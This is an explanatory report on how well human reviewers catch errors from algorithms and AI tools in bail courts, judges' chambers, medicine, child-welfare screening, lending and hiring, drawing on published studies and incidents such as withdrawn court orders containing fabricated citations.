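Finally, if a single person decided the Dane County cases, that person may just have been good at it. About one judge in ten in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm, and a trial that happened to involve one of them would have made human review look much better than it was in the rest of the court. For a county deciding how much to trust its judges' overrides, the 62-judge study is the better guide to how judges vary. The Dane County trial is still a warning that a tool's advice can be poor even where its predictions have some value.

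### Aims other than prediction

All these comparisons treat a good bail decision as an accurate forecast, but many people think a judge should do more than forecast. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who rely on them. A judge who cares about the court's standing might therefore override a score she couldn't defend in public, even if the scores are accurate on average.

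Angelova and colleagues reply that bail law in the city they studied leaves no room for other aims, but they also tested several. To allow for judges who cared mainly about serious crime, they weighted each offence by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. About a third of judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. But the judges who did better on fairness also tended to do better on accuracy, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. In every group the researchers examined, whether defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

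These checks can't rule out that judges have unrecorded aims, and judges respond to things other than risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Angelova and colleagues accept that if judges pursue aims the law forbids, the paper's results show only that judges do their legal job less well than the algorithm, not necessarily that they predict badly.

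The objection is much stronger at sentencing, where Virginia's judges, for example, had a recognised reason to be lenient with young defendants. So we can't assume that 90% of sentencing judges get their overrides wrong. At bail, mercy could explain why a judge releases someone with a high score, but not the larger group of mistakes in the mid-Atlantic city, where judges jailed people the algorithm would have released, most of whom would have stayed out of trouble.

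## What happens when judges use AI that writes text?

AI that writes text makes a judge's job as reviewer harder to define, because there is no single recommendation to accept or reject. A summary, an answer to a legal question or a draft ruling can contain dozens of statements, any of which could be wrong.

Suppose a clerk asks a language model to summarise the shoplifter's file. The summary mentions the court date he missed last year but leaves out a letter from the hospital that explains his absence. The judge could check every sentence of the summary against the file, find them all true, and still not learn why he missed the date.

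In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's rules on legal AI, Williams (2026) calls this an error of omission. An error of commission, such as an invented case, appears in the text, where a reviewer can check it. Nothing in the text points to an omission, so the reviewer can find it only by redoing the work.

| Output | Error of commission | Error of omission | What a full check takes |
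|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a case file | A wrong date or name | A document that the summary leaves out | Reading the file |
| Answer to a legal question | An invented case or quotation | A binding decision that the answer misses | Repeating the research |
| Draft ruling | Any of the above | An argument that the draft never addresses | Reading the file, repeating the research and thinking the case through |

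Fully checking an AI draft can take as long as doing the work without AI. If a ruling takes five hours to write and an AI draft of it takes two hours to check, the tool saves about three hours. If checking means rereading the file and repeating the research, it may save no time. Williams cites the term "verification-value paradox" for this problem.

Busy reviewers will probably check only part of the text, and small error rates add up over a long document. If a draft makes 40 factual or legal statements and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A reviewer who catches four out of five errors reduces that to about 8%, so a court that issued 1,000 such rulings would still publish nearly 80 with an error.

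Unlike a risk score, a ruling drafted by a language model comes with reasons. But Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warns that those reasons may not be what produced the model's answer, according to UChicago News. A judge can still test whether the reasons are sound, but if the model could have generated an equally fluent argument for the other side, a persuasive draft is weak evidence that the outcome is right.

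A judge who rewrites a correct AI draft can introduce errors. In one of Posner's experiments, AI models made no mistakes applying the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, while human judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Many bail judges likewise introduced errors when they overrode an algorithm's correct recommendation.

### How many judges use it

About 60% of US federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025 had used AI in their work, but only 22.4% used an AI tool weekly or daily. The survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), went to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 judges in the courts studied, and 112 replied.

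Even the 60% figure depends on the question. The survey listed 12 tools and asked how often the judge used each, and 38.4% answered "never" for all of them. On a later question about specific uses, 51% chose "I don't use AI in my work". Fifteen of these judges had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. They may have forgotten, or may not have thought occasional use counted.

Judges most often used AI for legal research (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Only two of the 110 judges who answered this question (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five said that it informed their decisions.

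With 112 replies, chance could move the 60% by about nine points either way. Judges who chose to reply may also differ from those who didn't, and some may have been reluctant to admit using AI. Use has probably grown since then. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report on judges who adopted AI early, some of whom used it to summarise long filings or draft written work.

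Judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and 39.8% said that others in their chambers used it for legal research. Some didn't know whether their staff used it. About a fifth formally prohibited it, and about a quarter had no official policy. One judge described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

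A judge who doesn't know that a memo came from a chatbot may not think to check whether the cases in it exist. Clerks make mistakes too, but they rarely invent a precedent, so a judge who is used to reviewing clerks' work may look for the wrong kind of error.

### Two orders that nobody had checked

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. Both chambers had a review process, but neither ruling had gone through it.

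Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to point out mistakes in it. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists them in a letter to the judge. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. It included quotations that were not in the earlier decisions it quoted. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed.

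Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Drafts normally went through several levels of review, including software that checks citations, but someone had put an early draft on the court's public record by mistake.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued a similarly flawed order on 20 July. It named people who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and relied on declarations from four people unconnected to it, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. He too said an early draft had gone out without the usual review, and blamed "a lapse in human oversight". Neither judge said in his letter whether he had read the draft himself.

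Both judges changed their procedures:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neals | Spoken ban on generative AI for researching or drafting opinions; several levels of review | Written ban; stricter review |
| Wingate | Several levels of review | A second law clerk must review every draft; staff attach a printout of every cited case |

Wingate's printouts should expose invented cases, since nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. They wouldn't have caught most of the errors that MeriTalk lists, which concerned the parties and evidence in the case itself. He depends on the second clerk to catch those by comparing the draft with the case file. Neals's ban is clearer now that it is in writing, but the intern had already broken both the spoken version and the law school's rule. A ban also doesn't catch errors when someone ignores it.

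These cases are weak evidence about how well human review works, because no review took place. They show that a chambers can have a sound process on paper and still publish a draft that skipped it. The problem had not gone away by November 2026, when Matthewman (2026) advised fellow judges in *Judges On AI* on how to vet their staff's use of AI.

A check also covers only the version that somebody read. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotes in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotes that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them.

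### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has run the first large trial of AI that helps judges with research and writing. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with the country's judiciary and randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges, to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
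| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Six 90-minute sessions on using the tool and checking its output |
| General training | 180 | Yes | A course on technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | The same general course |

JudgeGPT used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. When a judge asked a question, software searched 129,235 Pakistani rulings and statutes by keyword and passed the ten best-matching passages to the model. The answer included footnotes that the judge could open to read those passages. The footnotes make errors of commission easier to find but help less with omissions. If a binding ruling uses different words from the judge's question, the search may miss it, and the judge can't tell from the footnotes that it is missing.

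Access alone led to modest use of AI. Mehmood and colleagues report that after 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with general training had sent fewer than 50.

Training also changed what judges asked the tool to do. The course warned against open legal questions that aren't tied to a particular law or precedent, because the model is especially likely to invent answers to them. Judges who took the course asked fewer of these questions and used the tool more to improve text and write summaries. A judge who asks for a clearer version of her own paragraph already knows what it should say and can compare the two in a minute. She may have to do the research herself to check the answer to an open question. Summaries are harder to check than edits because they can leave things out.

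Judges in the two groups with access used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, they asked the AI to do something closer to judging, such as assess which decision was right or write the reasoning with little guidance.

Courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, about 20% of a district's judges had the tool and the targeted training. A district at that level resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year than it would have without any such judges, an increase of 6.3% over the average.

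The court records used for this estimate end in December 2024, before the general-training and control groups started their courses in February 2025. Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by how many of their judges were in the first wave of targeted training, in March 2024, rather than comparing the three groups. The result therefore can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, and it rests on a single year of data after the training.

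The estimated gain is also surprisingly large. If it came entirely from the trained judges, they must have resolved almost a third more cases on average (6.3% divided by 20%). Yet they sent only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. The estimate held up in several statistical checks, but the true effect may well be smaller.

The trial found no sign that quality suffered. Appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases for a 20-percentage-point rise in the share of trained judges. That is less than 1% of the usual rate, and the result was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections.

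The researchers used GPT to compare the writing in rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the courses. GPT rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers judged a sample of the pairs without knowing which ruling was which. Their choices matched GPT's 70.6% of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's.

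Appeals and text quality only indirectly measure whether judges decided correctly. People appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, and a clear, well-organised ruling can rest on a precedent that doesn't exist. The rulings also came from the judges' course submissions, so they may be the judges' better work. It will take years to learn whether higher courts reverse more of these decisions.

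Most importantly, the trial did not record how many wrong answers JudgeGPT gave or how many of them judges noticed. The results suggest that AI can help an overloaded court work faster without obvious harm, but they don't show that the judges' review prevented harm.

The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that the productivity gains are likely a minimum, because newer models write better and make fewer mistakes. That seems plausible for speed, but accuracy also depends on whether judges check less once they rarely find mistakes.

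### Default judgments: what happened when the assistant was wrong

A Stanford team counted errors in a task with definite right answers. When someone is sued and doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which lets the plaintiff win without a trial. Default judgments are common in debt collection. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so there is usually no opposing lawyer to notice mistakes, unlike in the cases before Neals and Wingate.

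Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to companies that buy old debts. In 4% of cases, a major defect, such as the company suing too late, should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% it should have required corrections before granting the judgment.

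The researchers built a "Default Assistant" on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. For each requirement, it works through four steps:

1. It finds the relevant pages among the roughly 55 in a typical file.
2. It picks out quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. Software checks that each quote or table really appears in the file and discards any that doesn't.
4. The model uses what is left to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and links to the evidence.

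The third step prevents invented quotations, though the model can still misread a real quotation or miss a page. The fourth step gives the reviewer a definite recommendation to accept or override, much like a risk assessment tool.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Everyone had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case. Three trained annotators had checked every case beforehand, and their majority view served as the answer key. These results cover five of the seven requirements; both groups did well on the other two.

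| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant | Fewer errors with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the suit is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% | 31% |
| Chain of companies that owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% |
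| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24% |

The reductions in errors are statistically significant for the first three rows, where students had to search many pages for a particular fact. Once the assistant found the fact, the students could check it quickly. Across all seven requirements, accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by about a quarter.

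Based on its accuracy figures, the assistant made roughly 100 mistakes in about 1,400 recommendations, and Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of them. But students working without the assistant got slightly more of those same items right, so it seems to have misled some students who would otherwise have answered correctly. The harm from this over-reliance was smaller than the benefit from the assistant's correct recommendations.

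Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the differences could be due to chance. They did slightly worse on the other requirement, which was whether the amount requested matched the original claim.

Much of the overall gain came from students rejecting fewer valid filings. The evidence on missed defects, which matter more to an absent defendant, is thinner. In 11 reviews, the filing had a defect serious enough to rule out a default judgment, and students caught eight without the assistant and nine with it. In another 18, the company had asked for too much money, and the number caught rose from 11 to 17 with the assistant.

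The students had more than twice as long per case as court staff do, and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use. They also used the assistant in only one four-hour session, whereas someone who has seen thousands of correct recommendations may stop opening the links. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study with the court that could show whether this happens.

### Being told to check, without knowing what to expect

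Courts now routinely require people to verify AI output, but they rarely have figures on how much checking a given tool needs. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing an AI-assisted document to understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review the document carefully. New York judges should also validate AI output before relying on it, according to official recommendations.

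Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, argues that doing this sensibly requires knowing how often a tool fails on a given task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. The state's rules and guidelines call for such evidence, but it mostly doesn't exist, and they prescribe training, checklists and sign-offs in its place. When New York's court system approves a tool for its staff, the approval means only that the technology is safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

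Williams cites a Mississippi law firm whose written policy required independent verification. A lawyer there filed documents with invented material anyway. Williams argues that the policy didn't specify how much checking the task needed. That criticism is fair, but knowing an error rate wouldn't help a lawyer who skips the check altogether.

Software can do some of the checking. Williams describes a test by Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson, who planted errors in the citations of legal briefs. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones. The systems reliably spotted cases that don't exist but were much worse at noticing when a brief misrepresented a real case. A judge who relied on them would still have to read the cited decisions, which is the harder part of checking.

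The kind of evidence Williams wants exists for software that sorts documents in large lawsuits. The set of documents is fixed, so lawyers can check a sample by hand and estimate how many relevant ones the software missed. Open-ended writing has no such set, but the Stanford study got around this by breaking a file into yes-or-no questions. It comes close to providing all three of Williams's figures for one task in one court, but nobody has done the same for draft rulings.

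How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer also affects how much checking its output needs. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers and lets models decline to answer. The firm defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the number of questions it guessed wrongly, divided by the number it either guessed wrongly or declined to answer. The most accurate model in the results, Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, answered 67% of the questions correctly and either guessed wrongly or declined to answer the rest.

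Whether a model guesses or declines when it can't answer a question matters a great deal to a reviewer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on half of the other 40, then 20 of its 80 answers are wrong, or one in four. If the second guesses on only 4% of them, fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. But a low guessing rate doesn't mean a model can answer many questions. The lowest rate on the firm's page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declines most of the questions it can't answer.

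The test measures what a model can recall, so none of these figures is an error rate for legal work. Legal research tools look up cases before they answer, which should reduce guessing. The test also can't measure omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the shoplifter's hospital letter.

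## Do doctors, social workers and lenders catch the machine's errors?

Reviewers in other professions catch some of the machine's errors, but the share varies widely. Physicians in one 2026 study prevented about a third of an AI's mistakes, while staff in Polish job centres hardly ever overrode the computer's recommendation. Medicine offers the clearest evidence because many medical questions have known answers. Researchers can show a physician advice they know is wrong and record whether the physician accepts it. They can't do this in a bail court, where nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

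### Physicians and an AI that cites its sources

Chanda and colleagues tested 46 physicians with CORA, an assistant they built for questions about skin disease. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, sends the most relevant passages to a language model, and returns the model's answer with the passages it cites. The model in this test was Llama 4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers.

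Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, going through three steps for each:

1. The physician chose an answer alone.
2. The physician saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported the answer.
3. The physician kept the original answer or changed it.

The researchers planted no errors. They relied on the model's own mistakes, which they could identify because every question had a known answer.

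Across 736 responses, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6% afterwards. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. But when the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer 35.4% of the time.

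This was possible because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. The study's figures imply this breakdown of the responses:

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

Physicians were initially wrong in 171 cases where CORA was right, and they switched to the right answer in 110 of them. They were initially right in 48 cases where CORA was wrong, and they switched to a wrong answer in 17. In six more cases, a physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one even though CORA had agreed with the right one. The net gain was 110 − 17 − 6 = 87 right answers out of 736, or 11.8 percentage points.

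Even a poor adviser could raise the average. Let *a* be the number of cases in which only the machine is right, and *b* the number in which only the physician is right. If physicians react to advice as they did in this study, and we ignore the six odd cases, the number of right answers changes by

0.643*a* − 0.354*b*

The physicians' average accuracy rises whenever the number of cases that only the machine got right is more than about 0.55 times the number that only the physicians got right on their own. If those numbers were 60 and 100, the physicians would gain about 39 right answers from the machine's advice and lose about 35, so their average would rise even though the machine was less accurate than they were. Higher average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are good at catching errors.

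CORA alone would have been right in 644 cases (87.5%), more than the physicians got right with its help. The physicians prevented 31 of its 92 errors by keeping their own right answers. In the 44 cases where CORA and the physician's first answer were both wrong, no physician ended up with the right answer. The physicians also failed to follow CORA in 67 cases where it was right. Only about a third of the 98 departures from CORA that affected accuracy were improvements, close to the rough estimate of 38% for bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

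The citations seem to have made a large difference. In 25 of the 48 cases in which only the physician was right, the physician thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, and kept the right answer in 23 of them. In the remaining 23 cases, the physician thought that at least one passage supported CORA's wrong answer, and kept the right one in only eight. Chanda and colleagues point out that no source could have supported a wrong answer. A passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the claim, and the physicians often didn't notice the difference.

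Apparent support also helped physicians correct their own errors. Physicians who were wrong adopted CORA's correct answer 77% of the time when they thought a passage supported it, and 34% of the time when they didn't. A court that gives its judges footnoted AI answers, as Pakistan's did with JudgeGPT, could expect both the benefit and the harm.

The figures on resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 78%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who were unsure of an answer may have been more likely to see support for a different one, so doubt rather than the citation may explain some of the changes. And every physician saw CORA's answer, so some of the overall gain could come from taking a second look at the question.

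### When researchers plant the wrong advice

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published *Automation Bias in Mammography*, now a standard reference on over-reliance in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, using a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The suggested ratings were correct for all ten practice images but wrong for 12 of the 40 images that followed.

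When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%.

Researchers later tested whether language models have a similar effect and whether training protects doctors from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o along with their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

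The physicians who received error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. For the accuracy of their top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. Using the AI's advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

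The averages understate the damage, because only half the cases contained errors. If the group with flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, its overall score of 76.1% implies that it got the top diagnosis right in only about 62% of the altered ones. That is a large drop from 90.5%, though the physicians would still have been right in most of these cases despite the bad advice. Some would have spotted the error, and others may not have looked at the recommendation.

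The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it can't show whether the training helped, since everyone had taken the course. It compares wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. Some physicians who got wrong advice may therefore have made mistakes because they lacked helpful advice, not because they believed the wrong advice. The mammography experiment has the same limitation. Chanda and colleagues avoided it by recording each physician's answer before showing the advice, so they could tell which right answers the physicians abandoned after seeing it.

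In another randomised study with a similar result, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests AI as a source of second medical opinions, cites this study.

### Doctors who ignore good advice

Doctors can also rely too little on AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

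The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent pieces of evidence, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital would usually do better to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have the radiologist use the AI's advice, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes.

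Over-reliance and under-reliance can occur in the same group of people, so this need not contradict the mammography experiment. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up 17 right answers because of wrong advice and failed to adopt right advice in 61 cases. Telling them to trust the AI less might have saved some of those 17 answers, but it would probably have led them to miss right advice more often.

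Newer trials with language models agree with Agarwal and colleagues that doctors have trouble improving on the AI, though several do find that its advice helps. *AI Consilium* summarises three of them:

| Trial | Did access to AI help physicians? | Compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis with GPT-4 | No significant improvement | The AI did well on its own in an exploratory comparison |
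| Goh and colleagues, patient care with GPT-4 | Higher scores, but they took longer | Physicians with the AI did not clearly do better |
| Everett and colleagues (2026), diagnosis | Yes, both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second | Physicians with the AI did not clearly do better |

GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so these trials probably understate what current AI can add. A stronger model would also be harder for physicians to improve on.

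Still, most of these studies used written cases, which give the physician and the AI the same facts. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question, or notice that the patient is sicker than the notes suggest. Agarwal and colleagues found a benefit from clinical histories, which shows that such information can be valuable. Trials with written cases, like the laboratory studies of bail, probably make human review look less useful than it is in practice.

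### Allegheny County: wrong scores on the screen

Workers on a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania caught many wrong scores during an unplanned test. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced a risk assessment tool in August 2016 to help them decide which reports to investigate. The tool draws on public records about the family, such as earlier contact with child welfare services, criminal cases and use of public benefits. It estimates the chances that the authorities will later remove a child from home and that someone will report the child again. The worker sees only the highest score, on a scale of 1 to 20, across all the children and both outcomes.

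If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen marks the case as a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still decide against investigating if a supervisor approves.

A software fault then caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs. Database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool could score a family as if it had no record of something that was in its file. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated what the tool should have displayed and compared both versions with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

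| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for a "mandatory" label, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for a "mandatory" label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen displayed a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Screen displayed a "mandatory" label by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, and the correct score was the same or lower | about 30% |

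The workers did use the tool. After its introduction, they investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they overrode 43% of the "mandatory" labels that appeared by mistake, compared with 34% of all "mandatory" labels, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Workers did even better when the displayed score was too low. In the middle range of displayed scores, they investigated reports with underestimated scores about twice as often as other reports with similar displayed scores. A report that should have had the "mandatory" label was as likely to lead to an investigation as one that had it, even when the fault had lowered the family's removal score by more than 12 points.

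The workers could do this because they had other information. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family in the county's records, which still showed the correct history that the tool had read as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people who start the job with a score already on the screen would do as well.

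Workers may have overridden wrong scores without noticing that they were wrong. Workers who decided from the call and the records alone would also have agreed with the correct score more often than with the wrong one. The change in decisions after August 2016 shows that at least some workers used the tool, but some may have turned to it only when a call was vague. This would be sensible, and it was what the county intended. It also suggests that workers were protected from the tool's errors by their own view of the case, rather than by any skill at detecting faulty scores.

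The study counts a score as an error if it differs from the one the tool should have displayed, but even the correct score may be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. The investigators' findings are better evidence. In the middle range, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The workers therefore seem to have had good reason to look into those reports. As in bail, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited.

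Workers were less successful at catching errors when the displayed score was too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with overestimated scores about as often as those with correct ones. That may be because missing a case of abuse can lead to a child's death, which is worse than burdening a family with a needless visit.

The workers corrected individual cases but don't seem to have identified the fault behind the errors. A worker who sees one implausibly low score may attribute it to a quirk of the formula, but comparing thousands of scores with the underlying records can reveal that the same inputs keep coming out as zero. Finding this kind of fault is therefore mainly the institution's job.

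### German lenders: green, yellow and red

Lenders in Germany use a system designed to send some cases to a person. In *Crediting Humans* (2025), Züger, Mahlow and colleagues studied how banks decide on consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They interviewed 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders, and held a group discussion with others from banks, credit agencies and consumer organisations.

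The software combines the bank's data on the applicant with a score from a credit agency, usually SCHUFA. The EU's top court has treated SCHUFA's scores as automated decisions in some circumstances. The software then displays a coloured light. Green means the front-desk adviser should generally approve the loan, and red means the adviser should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear recommendation, so the adviser passes the application to a risk analyst, who can consider further criteria and decide largely independently.

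The yellow light lets analysts spend their time on doubtful cases, but it helps only if the software can identify which cases are doubtful. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment was easily enough to live on until then. The software registered only that he had no income, which would have led to a refusal, so someone who understood his situation had to overrule it. In another case, the bank manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave because their circumstances didn't fit the form.

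These are good examples of private information, but bank staff also described overrides that sound much less well founded. An application can look fine until someone in the credit department remembers that another borrower from the same industry once defaulted. At some banks, according to a financial researcher, an employee can stop a loan because of a bad feeling about the applicant, even when all the figures look good. A single memorable default is weak evidence about the next borrower, just as the mid-Atlantic judges could learn almost nothing about the next defendant from one defendant's violent crime.

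Several people who worked closely with the software called it AI and overestimated what it could do, while managers explained that it followed fixed rules. This misunderstanding matters for oversight because people who think the software has learned from millions of loans may hesitate to contradict it. If they know it applies a list of rules, they can ask whether the rules fit the applicant.

Züger and colleagues conclude that human judgment remains indispensable in German consumer lending, especially for unusual cases. Their interviews support this for people like the man with the severance payment. The study describes what reviewers in a bank do, but it is a poor guide to how well they do it, because it gives no figures on how often staff override the software or how the resulting loans turn out. The interviewees may also have remembered cases in which a person's judgment helped more readily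 than cases in which a person got it wrong.

### Do professionals correct a discriminatory AI?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people in hiring and lending correct an AI that discriminates. In an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, participants followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

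The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they received money and chose how much to return, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained two kinds of model to predict how applicants did on these tasks. The "generic" AI used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

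In the summer of 2023, human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third of them had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many points each applicant had gained or lost for every characteristic, including gender, so participants who wanted to remove the discrimination could see where it was.

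Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's advice, whichever version they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The generic AI still changed whom participants picked. Participants favoured women when they had no AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. A reviewer who ignores much of the advice can therefore still pass on its bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up over many decisions.

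German participants also tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italian ones. These preferences affected their choices to the same extent with and without AI. So a company that replaced a biased tool with a fair one would remove one source of discrimination, but its staff's own preferences could still affect their choices.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is fair, but the experiment's design discouraged participants from correcting the AI. They earned more if the people they chose added more numbers or returned more money, but nothing extra for treating applicants equally. The generic AI was also the more accurate of the two in the researchers' checks, at about 92% compared with 85%. A participant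 who noticed the points for gender might have kept them, hoping to earn more.

Many workplaces reward similar behaviour. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and said they would not challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that reviewers be able to override the output. Participants in this experiment could do so, but they had no reason to use that power against discrimination.

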